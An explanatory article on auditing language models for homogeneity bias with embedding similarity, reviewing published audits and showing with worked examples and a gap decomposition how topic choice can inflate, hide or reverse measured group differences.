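# Separating topic from group bias when text similarity is used to measure stereotyping in generated text

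## How similarity between generated texts is used to measure stereotyping

A language model such as ChatGPT shows homogeneity bias when it tends to portray the members of some social groups as more alike than the members of others. Researchers audit a model for this bias by prompting it to write many short texts about several groups, then checking whether the texts about one group resemble each other more than the texts about another group do. Suppose a model writes 500 stories about Asian American women that mostly follow one plot, and 500 about White American men with widely varying plots. The audit would count the difference as evidence of bias, even if all 1,000 stories were flattering.

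Much of the earlier research on bias looked for links between a group and a particular trait. In 2021, Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou found that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, associated Muslims with violence when it completed pieces of text. For tests like this, researchers need some idea beforehand of which trait to look for. Similarity tests don't require that, which is much of their appeal, but the score doesn't show what the texts have in common. The method is now established in the field. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), divides research on implicit bias in generated text into work on character descriptions, story themes and homogeneity bias.

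### Why uniformity counts as stereotyping

The idea comes from social psychology, where researchers study it as perceived group variability. In 1980 Patricia Linville and Edward Jones reported that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Other psychologists found the same pattern for gender, age, race, political orientation and college majors.

*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) recounts how research from the 1990s on complicated the older finding that people see outsiders as more uniform than their own group. Members of socially dominant groups did see outsiders as more uniform, but members of subordinate groups tended to see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. Together, these results suggest that status matters, since people on both sides see the subordinate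 group as less varied. This revision is important for audits because a language model has no group of its own, so a rule about insiders and outsiders doesn't predict what it will write. But if a model reproduces the status pattern found in people, its texts about lower-status groups should be more alike.

Psychologists treat perceived uniformity as a form of stereotyping because, in several experiments, people who came to see a group as more varied also stereotyped it less and showed less prejudice and discrimination towards it. Those experiments measured people's views rather than the text a model writes, which is what an audit measures. Lee and colleagues argue that uniform portrayals could lead readers to see groups as uniform, which is plausible, but their study did not include readers.

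### From texts to a score

Auditors can't compare millions of pairs of stories by eye, so they first use a model called an encoder to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The encoder is usually not the model under audit. In the study by Lee and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the texts and BERT, an older and much smaller language model, encoded them. Texts that the encoder treats as alike get embeddings that lie close together. The kind of BERT embedding used in that study has 768 numbers, and hardly any of them has a meaning that a person could name. If the whole list is pictured as an arrow starting from zero, the useful information is in the arrow's direction.

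Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point the same way. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

where the top is the dot product (multiply the lists number by number and add up the results) and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

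Suppose each text is represented by just two numbers, and three texts about group A have the embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). Each embedding has length 5, so the denominator in the similarity formula is always 25. The dot product of the first pair is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, which gives a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The other two pairs give 15/25 = 0.60 and 20/25 = 0.80. The average over all pairs of texts about a group is its mean pairwise similarity, which is about 0.79 for group A. If the texts about group B have the embeddings (0, 5), (4, 3) and (5, 0), their similarities are 0.60, 0 and 0.80, with a mean of about 0.47. An auditor would report a gap of 0.32 and call group A more homogeneous, although the groups differ in only one text out of three.

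With $n$ texts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the general formula is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the embeddings of the texts about the group. The number of pairs grows quickly. Three texts make 3 pairs, and 500 texts make 124,750.

A high mean similarity is not enough to show group bias, since a model may write in much the same way about everybody. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people looked at images and wrote down the objects, concepts and feelings that came to mind, and a GPT model produced its own associations. The GPT answers were more alike within a social group than the human ones, but they were nearly as alike between groups, so the result reflects the model's general monotony. Homogeneity bias requires similarity to differ from one group to another, so audits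 report the gaps between groups.

### The ChatGPT audit of 2023

Lee and colleagues were the first to measure homogeneity bias in this way. They audited gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, as it stood on 25 July 2023. The audit covered eight groups, made up of men and women who were African, Asian, Hispanic or White Americans. The prompts asked for a 30-word text in one of 13 formats, including a story, a biography, a social media profile, a self-introduction, and tragic, funny, romantic and horror stories. A typical prompt was "Write a 30-word story about an Asian American woman." The texts averaged 26.6 words.

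Eight groups and 13 formats make 104 prompts. The researchers collected 500 texts for each prompt, 52,000 in all, because pilot runs with 10 or 100 had given unstable results. ChatGPT refused only 50 times, and the researchers replaced those refusals with new texts.

They took their embeddings from the second-to-last layer of BERT, a choice they had registered before the analysis. (A layer is one of the successive stages in which the encoder processes a text.) Then they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of texts that came from the same prompt, nearly 13 million pairs. They never compared a horror story with a biography, so a group could not look varied merely because its texts mixed several formats. Texts in some formats are still more alike than in others (self-introductions all share a similar structure), so the statistical model gave each format its own baseline.

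Lee and colleagues standardized the similarity scores by subtracting the overall average from each one and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. A pair of texts with average similarity therefore scores 0, and a pair one standard deviation more similar than average scores 1. The means for the eight groups were as follows.

| Group | Men | Women | Women minus men |
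|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Asian Americans | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Hispanic Americans | -0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| White Americans | -0.21 | -0.21 | 0.00 |

Texts about each of the three minorities were more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, and minority texts remained the more alike under six alternative encoder settings. A gap of 0.33 is noticeable without being dramatic. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60 times in 100, where no bias would give 50. (They don't quite follow one, having a long tail of unusually dissimilar pairs, so this is only a rough translation.)

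The racial gap is the result that needs explaining, because the gender gap was far smaller, at 0.037 standard deviations. The table shows that almost all of the gender gap came from Hispanic Americans, and that there was no detectable difference between men and women among White Americans.

Among the stories about African American men, the most similar pair scores 1.57. Both stories describe a man in a world divided by prejudice who overturns stereotypes through his compassion and inspires others to unite, and they share whole phrases. The least similar pair scores -4.98. In one story, a man shuts his eyes, feels history weighing on him and steps forward to remake his legacy. In the other, a man wakes up in a world where skin colour has stopped mattering. Lee and colleagues offer such examples as evidence that the measure tracks real similarity, and it clearly does at the extremes.

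They also suggest two possible sources of the bias. Both are speculative because outsiders cannot inspect ChatGPT's training data. The data may contain fewer texts about minorities, giving the model a narrower range of examples. Or the data may associate each minority with a few stereotypical traits, leading the model to repeat the same ideas. In the second case, the texts would be similar largely because they share the same topics.

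### Later audits

The method soon spread to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, Lee and Jeon (2025) compared Black faces with each other, rather than with White faces, by how typically Black their features looked. They used matched pairs of computer-generated faces, each showing the same fictional person with more and with less typical features, and asked three models for a 50-word story about the person in the picture. The prompt never named a race or gender, so any difference between the stories had to start from the face.

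Stories about the more typical faces were more alike in all three models, by 0.044 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini, 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.080 for Llama 3.2. These effects are small, and in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 they came from the women's faces; for men's faces the difference was slightly negative. Another study by an overlapping team used photographs of real people and found no significant effect of racial typicality. The evidence for this effect is therefore weaker than that for the racial gap in ChatGPT.

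Stories about Black women were more alike than stories about Black men by 0.63 standard deviations in GPT-4o mini and 0.40 in Llama 3.2, more than ten times the gender gap in the ChatGPT audit. Lee and Jeon report 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo, but that column of their appendix exactly repeats the results for facial typicality. Their analysis with both factors gives a gap of about 0.23, so the lower figure is probably a copying error. The studies differ in models, prompts and encoder, so it is hard to tell which difference made the gender gap so much larger.

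All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Several audits from 2026 study related questions, but none repeats the ChatGPT design on a current model. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) covers 12 models up to OpenAI's GPT-5 series and rates the personas they invent on 16 dimensions of bias. The GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series had the highest average bias scores, and older models such as GPT-4o had the lowest. This is a reason not to assume that the problem has disappeared in newer models, though the scores don't measure whether texts about one group are more alike than texts about another. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) compares texts by word overlap instead of embeddings, and finds that stories on the same topic are somewhat more alike when they share a nationality. It reports averages over nationalities, so it doesn't show whether a model portrays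 some of them as more uniform than others.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) applies a similar audit to image generators. It subtracts the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within a group, using two encoders, one for images in general and one for faces only. For images classified as Asian, the gap in Google's Imagen 4 Fast was 0.106 with the general encoder and 0.083 with the face encoder. The general encoder also gave the larger gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The paper takes this as a sign that the pictures resemble each other more in style than in the faces. Part of the apparent uniformity in how a model depicts people may therefore come from other features of the picture.

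### Similar people or similar subjects

Texts raise the same difficulty, as the example pairs suggest. Even the two least similar stories about African American men are arguably both about race and the hope of getting past it. The most similar pair of stories that Lee and Jeon print has a cosine similarity of 0.97, and both are about a woman called Maya who starts a community garden in a bustling city. Two stories about community gardens will tend to have similar embeddings whichever group the gardener belongs to.

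Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that modern encoders favour shared themes over shared detail because developers train them mainly to match and retrieve texts. They had people rate 90 pairs of model-written answers for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between these ratings and embedding similarity was 0.417, where 1 means both put the pairs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.606. Their encoder was much newer than BERT and their texts were not about social groups, so the figures do not carry over directly. They do show that two texts can have very similar embeddings when readers find their content only moderately alike.

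This matters only if models write about different subjects for different groups, and there is evidence that they do. Li Lucy and David Bamman found in 2021 that GPT-3 wrote about family, emotions and body parts when the main character was feminine, and about politics, war, sports and crime when the character was masculine. The prompts in the ChatGPT audit specified the format of each text and the group, but mostly left the subject to the model. If ChatGPT chose from a narrower range of subjects for African Americans than for White Americans, the texts about African Americans would be more alike on average, even if it treated the two groups identically whenever it wrote about the same subject.

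Research on whether different models write alike faces a similar problem. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) notes that when several models answer one prompt with similar stories, the similarity may come from the models' habits, the prompt, or both, and the raw score cannot separate them. Lee and Jeon acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, which cannot show whether certain topics, including stereotyped ones, come up more often for more typical faces. Lee and colleagues examined this issue for ChatGPT with a topic analysis and two follow-up experiments. How much of the 0.33 gap would remain if the texts covered the same topics for every group?

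## How topic changes a similarity score

A group's mean pairwise similarity depends on how often its texts share a topic and on how similar texts on that topic tend to be.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how sharing a prompt and sharing a model affect similarity, while checking a claim that different language models all write alike. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt had a median of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. A shared prompt also fixes the format and rough length, so the whole increase can't be attributed to topic. Sharing a model made little difference by comparison. When the prompts were unrelated, two answers from the same model scored 0.111 and two from different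 models scored 0.109.

Some topics also produce more uniform writing than others. The same researchers asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 subjects, with 50 answers per model and subject. The average similarity among one model's answers ranged from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time. If a model wrote only metaphors about time for one group and only about food for another, the groups' similarity scores would differ by about 0.11, even if the model treated both groups identically on either subject.

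Stock ideas explain only part of this. About 80% of the answers about time compared it to a river, but hope was the fourth most uniform subject, at 0.839, even though its most common idea appeared in only 24% of a sample of answers. Among answers to the same prompt, a pair with the same idea scored higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### From topic shares to mean similarity

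Suppose every text has exactly one topic. Let $p_t$ be the share of a group's texts on topic $t$, and let $c(t,s)$ be the average similarity between a text on topic $t$ and a text on topic $s$. If an auditor picks two of the group's texts at random, the chance that the first is on topic $t$ and the second on topic $s$ is $p_t p_s$. Averaging over all combinations gives the group's mean pairwise similarity:

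$$\bar{s} = \sum_t \sum_s p_t \, p_s \, c(t,s)$$

(No text forms a pair with itself, so in a finite sample the chances are very slightly different. With 500 texts this makes almost no difference.)

The simplest case has two topics, hardship and everything else. Take the following invented similarities, the same for every group: two hardship texts score 0.60 on average, two other texts score 0.30, and a hardship text paired with another text scores 0.25. Let 42% of the texts about the first group be about hardship, against 4% for the second. These shares are close to the ones that Lee and colleagues found in ChatGPT's texts about African and White Americans. The first group's mean similarity is

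$$0.42^2 \times 0.60 + 0.58^2 \times 0.30 + 2 \times 0.42 \times 0.58 \times 0.25 = 0.329$$

and the second group's is

$$0.04^2 \times 0.60 + 0.96^2 \times 0.30 + 2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 \times 0.25 = 0.297$$

An audit would report a gap of 0.032 and call the first group more homogeneous. Yet the model treats the two groups alike within each topic, because the three similarities are the same for both. The whole gap comes from the topic shares. (It is in raw cosine units, so it can't be set beside the 0.33 standard deviations of the ChatGPT audit.)

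A larger share of hardship texts does not always mean higher similarity. A third group with a hardship share of 19%, close to ChatGPT's figure for Hispanic Americans, has a mean similarity of 0.295, slightly below that of the group with 4%.

The reason is geometric. If every embedding in a group is scaled to length 1, the average of the embeddings is shorter than 1, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel. The squared length of the average equals the mean similarity (again leaving aside the pairing of texts with themselves), so one minus the squared length measures how spread out the texts are. Schaeffer and colleagues use this identity to split the spread of a pool of answers into the spread within each model and the spread between the models' averages. The same split works for topics. In the example, the spread within topics is $0.40p + 0.70(1-p)$, where $p$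 is the hardship share, and the spread between topics is $0.40\,p(1-p)$.

| Hardship share | Spread inside topics | Spread between topics | Total spread | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.688 | 0.015 | 0.703 | 0.297 |
| 19% | 0.643 | 0.062 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| 42% | 0.574 | 0.097 | 0.671 | 0.329 |

Raising the hardship share from 4% to 19% replaces loosely related texts with tightly related ones, which lowers the spread within topics by 0.045. But it also gives a group that had nearly one topic a second one, which raises the spread between topics by slightly more. With these numbers, mean similarity falls until the hardship share reaches 12.5%, then rises, returning to the 4% group's level only at 21%.

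Two properties of a group's topics affect its similarity score, and they can have opposite effects. One is concentration, which is how often two texts share a topic. The other is the tightness of each topic, which is how alike texts on it are. In the example, the group with the highest similarity is the least concentrated. Only 51% of its pairs share a topic, compared with 92% for the group with 4% hardship texts, but it scores higher because the topic its texts share is tight.

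This weakens one argument in the ChatGPT audit. Lee and colleagues found that texts about White Americans were the least alike but not the most widely spread over topics, and took this as a sign that topic could not fully explain the gap in similarity. They may be right, and they have better evidence for that conclusion, but the spread over topics can't establish it, because texts about White Americans could be concentrated in a few topics whose texts vary widely.

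Ecologists have faced the same problem with species instead of topics. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives the same double sum and notes that one minus the sum is the expected dissimilarity of two individuals picked at random, known as Rao's quadratic entropy. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) points out that two communities can have equally diverse mixes of species by a standard count but differ in Rao's measure if one contains species that resemble each other.

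### Splitting a gap into two parts

In real audits the similarities may differ between groups as well as the topic shares. Write $p^A$ and $c_A$ for the shares and similarities of group A, and $p^B$ and $c_B$ for those of group B. The gap then splits exactly:

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_{t,s} \left(p^A_t p^A_s - p^B_t p^B_s\right) c_B(t,s) \; + \; \sum_{t,s} p^A_t p^A_s \left[c_A(t,s) - c_B(t,s)\right]$$

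The first sum, the composition part, holds group B's similarities fixed and changes only the topic shares. The second sum, the within-topic part, holds group A's topic shares fixed and changes only the similarities.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this idea in 1955 as a way to compare rates between populations with different make-ups. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied a regression version to wages, to find out how much of the gap between men and women came from differences in things like education and experience, and how much remained between workers who were alike in those respects. Here pairs of texts replace workers, and the two topics in a pair replace education.

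In the example of the groups with 42% and 4% hardship texts, if the model also writes more uniformly about the first group whatever the topic, so that each of its three similarities is 0.03 higher, that group's mean similarity rises from 0.329 to 0.359 and the gap between the groups rises from 0.032 to 0.062. The composition part of the gap is still 0.032, and the within-topic part is 0.03. An auditor who saw only the total would think the model's extra uniformity about the first group was about twice as large as it is within a topic.

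The mix of topics can also hide a difference between groups. If we add the 0.03 to the second group instead, which has few hardship texts, its score becomes 0.327 against 0.329 for the first, and the audit shows almost no gap. The model writes more uniformly about the second group on every topic, but the first group's larger share of hardship texts, which are very similar to each other, offsets this in the total score. A small total gap therefore doesn't prove equal treatment, and controlling for topic can increase the measured bias.

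Despite its name, the "within-topic part" also includes pairs of texts on different topics. It compares the similarity between a hardship text and a cooking text about one group with the similarity between such a pair about the other group. In the group with 42% hardship texts, these mixed pairs make up 49% of all pairs. An auditor who compares only texts on the same topic leaves them out, and so won't in general recover the second sum in the formula.

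### The choice of baseline

The formula above uses group B's similarities to calculate the composition part. It could use group A's instead, but then the within-topic part has to use group B's topic shares. The group whose similarities stay fixed is called the baseline. When one group's similarities are higher by the same amount in every topic, as in the example with 0.03, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the result. Otherwise it can change both parts a great deal.

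Suppose the first group keeps the original similarities, but two hardship texts in the second group score only 0.30, the same as any other same-topic pair. The model then has one stock hardship story for the first group and many different ones for the second. Because the second group has so few hardship texts, its mean similarity falls only slightly, to 0.296, and the gap remains 0.032. The two baselines lead to very different explanations of this gap.

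| Baseline | Composition part | Within-topic part | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (42% hardship) | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Second group (4% hardship) | -0.021 | 0.053 | 0.032 |

The apparent effect of topic depends on which group is the baseline, though either choice gives a correct calculation. With the first group as baseline, we estimate its score as if it had the second group's topics. It would lose nearly all of its stock hardship stories and the gap would vanish, so topic seems to explain the whole gap. With the second group as baseline, we estimate its score as if it had the first group's topics. It would gain many varied hardship stories and become less uniform, which would widen the gap, so the existing difference in topics seems to narrow it.

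*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that such reversals happen with real data. In one set of intensive-care patients, the hospital death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the baseline, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the baseline, the same differences accounted for minus 0.7 points, although this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one of the two parts of the gap changed sign when the baseline was switched in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model. Most of these reversals were not statistically significant, but the researchers also prove that reversals can occur even with unlimited data.

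*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the average of the two groups as a standard choice of baseline, next to either group alone. In the example above, averaging the two rows would give a composition part of 0.006 and a within-topic part of 0.027. Those averages are not the answer to either question, and they hide that the two answers have opposite signs. Quintero and colleagues make the same objection and recommend that analysts always report both baselines. That seems right for similarity audits too, since a second baseline takes almost no extra work once the auditor has topic labels.

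Auditors should also check how many texts each figure is based on. If 4% of the first group's 500 texts are about hardship, that group's hardship similarity comes from 20 texts, or 190 pairs. The second group has 210 such texts, or 21,945 pairs. Using the second group as the baseline gives the estimate from 20 texts about a hundred times the weight it has in the first group's own score.

### Similarity between texts about different groups

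Some audits compare texts about one group with texts about another, to see whether the model keeps the groups apart. Topic enters this score through both groups' shares:

$$\bar{s}_{AB} = \sum_t \sum_s p^A_t \, p^B_s \, c(t,s)$$

With the original invented similarities and hardship shares of 42% and 4%, the similarity score between the groups is 0.284, which is lower than the score within either group (0.329 and 0.297). The score is lower only because the model writes about hardship more often for one group, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the model writes about each group in a distinct way. If both groups had the same topic shares, the score between them would equal the score within each.

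When the similarities are the same for every group, a difference in topic shares can push the between-group score below the average of the two within-group scores, but not above it. The shortfall, 0.029 here, is half the squared distance between the groups' average embeddings. This makes the between-group score easier to interpret than the within-group gap, which differences in topic shares can raise or lower.

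The image-generator audit described earlier subtracts a between-group average from a within-group one. This is a sensible way to remove a model's general monotony, but it doesn't remove the effect of topic. In the example, it leaves 0.045 for the first group and 0.013 for the second, which are still 0.032 apart because subtracting the same number from both doesn't change the difference. With more than two groups, each group has its own between-group average, which also depends on topic shares.

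### Closeness to an average vector

A third kind of score gives each text its own number by comparing it with an average vector, or centroid. If the centroid is the average of all the texts about a group, a high score means that a text is typical of that group. This score carries much the same information as mean pairwise similarity. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine between a group's texts and their centroid equals the centroid's length, which is the square root of the mean similarity. In the example, this is 0.57 for one group and 0.54 for the other.

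The influence of topic is easier to see in the scores of single texts. Against the centroid of the group with 42% hardship texts, an average hardship text scores 0.69 and an average text on another topic scores 0.49. Against the centroid of the group with 4% hardship texts, the hardship text scores lower than the other text, at 0.48 compared with 0.55. How typical the same hardship story looks therefore depends on what the group's other texts are about.

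The centroid can also represent a stereotype. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, built one centroid for male stereotypes and one for female stereotypes. They compiled lists of about 200 stereotyped words for each, put the words into short sentences such as "This is ___", and averaged the embeddings. A sentence $x$ then gets the score

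$$\text{bias}(x) = \cos(x, m) - \cos(x, f)$$

where $m$ is the male centroid and $f$ the female one. A positive score means that the sentence is closer to the male stereotype.

Six models wrote 23,400 short texts for the study, each in the voice of a working person in India. The prompts varied the person's gender, occupation and personality. Each text has six to eight sentences and takes the score of its most extreme sentence, on the theory that readers notice that one most. Averaging the sentence scores instead gives the same direction, male or female, for 87% of the texts, and taking the median does so for 77%.

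For any score that belongs to a single text, a group's average is $\sum_t p_t \, d(t)$, where $d(t)$ is the average score of texts on topic $t$. The topic shares $p_t$ enter once instead of in pairs, but topic can influence the average just as strongly if $d(t)$ varies enough between topics. That variation depends partly on the word lists. The Hindi list for men includes the words for mathematics, hammer and truck, and the one for women includes kitchen, food and saree. A sentence about a kitchen will therefore tend to score as female whether a man or a woman is cooking, and under the most-extreme-sentence rule it may determine the score of the whole text.

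Topic probably doesn't affect the Hindi and English scores equally. Kumar and colleagues write that they translated the English lists to keep the languages parallel, but the lists they print differ a good deal. The English male nouns all name male figures, such as uncle, king and wizard, and include no tools or school subjects. In five of the six models, texts written without a personality leaned male more often in Hindi than in English. The researchers suggest grammatical gender and cultural context as reasons, but their comparison can't rule out the difference in word lists.

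Male and female personas have the same 50 occupations, half stereotyped as male and half as female, so differences in occupation can't produce a gap between the genders. Each occupation also comes with a set task, such as a repair checklist for a mechanic or a weekly meal plan for a house cook, but the subject matter can still differ within a task. When Llama 3.3 wrote as a domestic worker with a psychopathic personality, the female persona planned to sell the household's cooking oil and shrink the family's clothes, while the male persona ordered biryani at the household's expense and considered a nap.

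Personality comparisons lack this protection, because telling a model to be manipulative changes what it writes about. The study's main finding is that dark traits, above all Machiavellianism and psychopathy, move texts towards the male stereotype. But the English list of male words includes bribe, bully, cheat, deceive and threaten, so a text may land near the male centroid just because it is about scheming. Results in the appendix also cast doubt on the finding. For male personas in English, texts with low psychopathy scored at least as male as texts with high psychopathy in all six models. In Llama 3.3 the averages were 0.026 for low and 0.013 for high. If ruthlessness itself drove the score, a self-controlled and considerate character should not score higher. Both prompts may lead the model to write about rules, risk and self-control, which score as male either way.

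Three annotators compared pairs of texts matched for occupation and gender, one generated with a personality in the prompt and one without. By majority vote, they judged the text with a personality more stereotyped in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality prompts increase stereotyping. It is weaker evidence that the similarity score measures stereotyping, because the reported check compares the annotators' choices with the type of prompt and not with the scores of the two texts.

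Setting the occupation in the prompt also prevents this study from detecting whether a model would make most women nurses and most men engineers if the prompt left the occupation open. Whether an audit should count that difference as bias depends on whether it is meant to measure the total effect of the group label or only its direct effect.

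## Whether topic should be held fixed

In an audit like the one of ChatGPT, the researcher picks the group label, which can affect the topic the model writes about, and the topic then affects the wording. The label can also affect the wording directly, for instance if a model writes about cooking for every group but gives all its Hispanic American cooks the same wise grandmother. The label can therefore affect text similarity both through topic and directly. Its total effect includes both paths, while its direct effect excludes the path through topic. Statisticians call topic a mediator because part of the label's effect passes through it.

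Let $S(g)$ be the average similarity of two texts about group $g$ when the model is free to choose the topic, and let $S(g,t)$ be the average when the auditor sets the topic of both texts to $t$. For groups A and B,

$$\text{total effect} = S(A) - S(B)$$

$$\text{direct effect at topic } t = S(A,t) - S(B,t)$$

Each topic has its own direct effect. For example, a model might write nearly the same hardship story about a group every time but write varied cooking stories about it. A single figure for the direct effect is therefore an average over topics, and choosing how to weight them raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for the two-part split.

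Because the auditor assigns the label, topic can't have influenced it, and the unadjusted difference between the groups already estimates the total effect. Adjusting for topic estimates a different quantity, which excludes any effect the label has by changing the topic, so it doesn't make the estimate of the total effect more accurate.

### When users choose the topic

The causal structure is different when the texts come from real use. A user's purpose, such as finding a recipe or writing a school essay on civil rights, affects both which group they mention and what the text is about. Purpose is then a confounder, a common cause of the group label and the similarity. If users mostly mention Italian Americans when they want cooking stories and African Americans when they want essays on civil rights, the two sets of texts will differ in similarity even if the model treats the groups identically,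 and an auditor who ignores purpose will wrongly attribute that difference to the model.

Only the topic the user asked for should be held fixed. If someone asks for a story about a nurse and the model makes it a story about poverty, the poverty came after the group label and is a mediator, just as in an audit. Both kinds of topic can occur in one conversation, so the auditor should adjust for the requested topic and not for the topic of the finished text.

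In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) had GPT-3 continue sentences about 2,154 main characters from 402 works of contemporary fiction, five times per sentence. Sentences about women in novels may already concern different topics from sentences about men, so the prompts could have caused some of the differences between the generated stories. GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a woman in one continuation and a man in another, so the researchers could compile 7,334 paired stories with identical prompts.

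Matching the prompts reduced the differences in topic but did not remove them. Across all stories, the family topic took up 1.4 percentage points more of the text when the main character was feminine than when the character was masculine. In the matched stories, the difference was 0.7 points. (There were 50 topics, so the average topic took up 2%.) Politics took up more of the text in stories with masculine main characters, but matching reduced that difference from 0.8 points to 0.3. Appearance took up more in stories with feminine main characters, and that difference fell only from 0.7 points to 0.6. The prompts probably caused some of the original differences, but the matched set also left out characters whose names indicated their gender, so the two sets differ in more than the prompts.

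Even the matched stories don't show that gender changed the topic. GPT-3 generated the pronoun as part of the story, so a plot that was already turning to war may have made "he" more likely. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by putting the gender label in the prompt, so that it comes before the story.

### Sorting finished texts by topic

An auditor who wants the direct effect could let the model write freely, sort the texts by topic afterwards and compare the groups within each topic. This can add a selection error, because the topic of a finished text depends on more than the group label.

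Suppose that half of a model's stories about any group begin in a sombre mood and half in a cheerful one. Two hardship stories have a similarity score of 0.60 if they share a mood and 0.40 if they don't, regardless of group. For group A, 56% of the sombre stories and 28% of the cheerful ones become hardship stories. For group B, 8% of the sombre stories and none of the cheerful ones do. Hardship stories then make up 42% of the stories about group A and 4% of those about group B, as in the earlier example.

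All of group B's hardship stories are sombre, so their mean similarity is 0.60. A third of group A's are cheerful, which lowers their mean to 0.51. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model writes more uniformly about group B when the topic is hardship. If the prompt had asked for hardship stories without specifying a mood, half would have been sombre for either group and both means would have been 0.50. The direct effect of the label is therefore zero, and the gap of 0.09 comes entirely from selecting texts by topic, which the label and the mood jointly caused.

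The error can go in either direction. It is most likely when a topic is much more common in texts about some groups than others, which is also when auditors most want to control for topic. The comparison by Lee and colleagues within ChatGPT's hardship texts could have this error. Fewer than 4% of the texts about White Americans were about hardship, and those few may be unusual in other ways too. Setting the topic in the prompt avoids the error because the comparison then includes every text.

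### The argument for removing topic

Calling a similarity gap homogeneity bias implies that the model portrays the members of a group as alike. This is misleading if most of the gap arises because the group's stories share a subject, since the model has then mainly written about the members in similar circumstances.

Similarity is also a poor measure of subject choice for those who do care about it, because giving a group more texts on one topic can raise or lower its score. Measuring the topics directly is better. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) does this with a score called topic divergence, which compares each of two groups' topic shares with the average of the two. This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It rises as the shares move apart and, unlike a similarity score, is 0 only when they are identical.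 The auditor can also look up which topics are responsible for the difference.

Some differences in topic also reflect real differences in experience. Ghosal and colleagues, who otherwise criticize narrow topics, note that queer people in India are more likely than others to face discrimination at work, so it is realistic for a model to mention discrimination more often when it writes about queer people in an Indian workplace.

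*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of model-written stories, suggests that most links between a group and its circumstances are of this unremarkable kind. In the study, 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a religion or an income level, and placed them in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Other models then extracted the character's other traits from the story. With the languages pooled, 784 pairs of traits occurred together at least twice as often as expected in at least one model. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated 118 of these pairs (15%) as harmful stereotypes. The others included older people being retired and farm workers living in the countryside. Stories about older people may well be more alike because so many of the characters are retired, and few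 people would want an audit to count that as bias.

### Topic choice as a stereotype

The argument against holding topic fixed is that steering a group towards a few subjects is itself stereotyping, so controlling for topic removes the harm from the measurement. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, asked Google's Gemma 3 about its holiday plans while it played different people. In one answer, a cisgender man planned a small gathering with his parents and siblings. In another, a gay man complained that his family didn't understand, and that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". As the researchers point out, neither answer is a problem by itself. The problem appears only when the model keeps giving gay characters the family conflict. An auditor who compared only the stories about family conflict could find the two groups equally varied, but would miss how often each group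 got such a story.

The study covers four open-weight models and five settings, with 18,600 texts for each combination of model and setting. In every reported combination, texts about queer people differed in topic from texts about other people. Simulated doctors talked disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition with queer patients and covered a broader range of complaints with other patients. Topics differed less between groups in letters of recommendation, where all groups shared many topics, so the models can write about queer people without shifting the topic.

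Readers also notice the difference. The researchers removed all identity terms from a sample of the everyday conversations and asked LGBTQ+ annotators to guess whether each speaker was queer. From the guesses, they estimate that the identity was still evident in 38% of Gemma's queer characters and 74% of Llama 3.3's. These estimates are approximate because they depend on the assumption that annotators guess at random when a text gives no clue.

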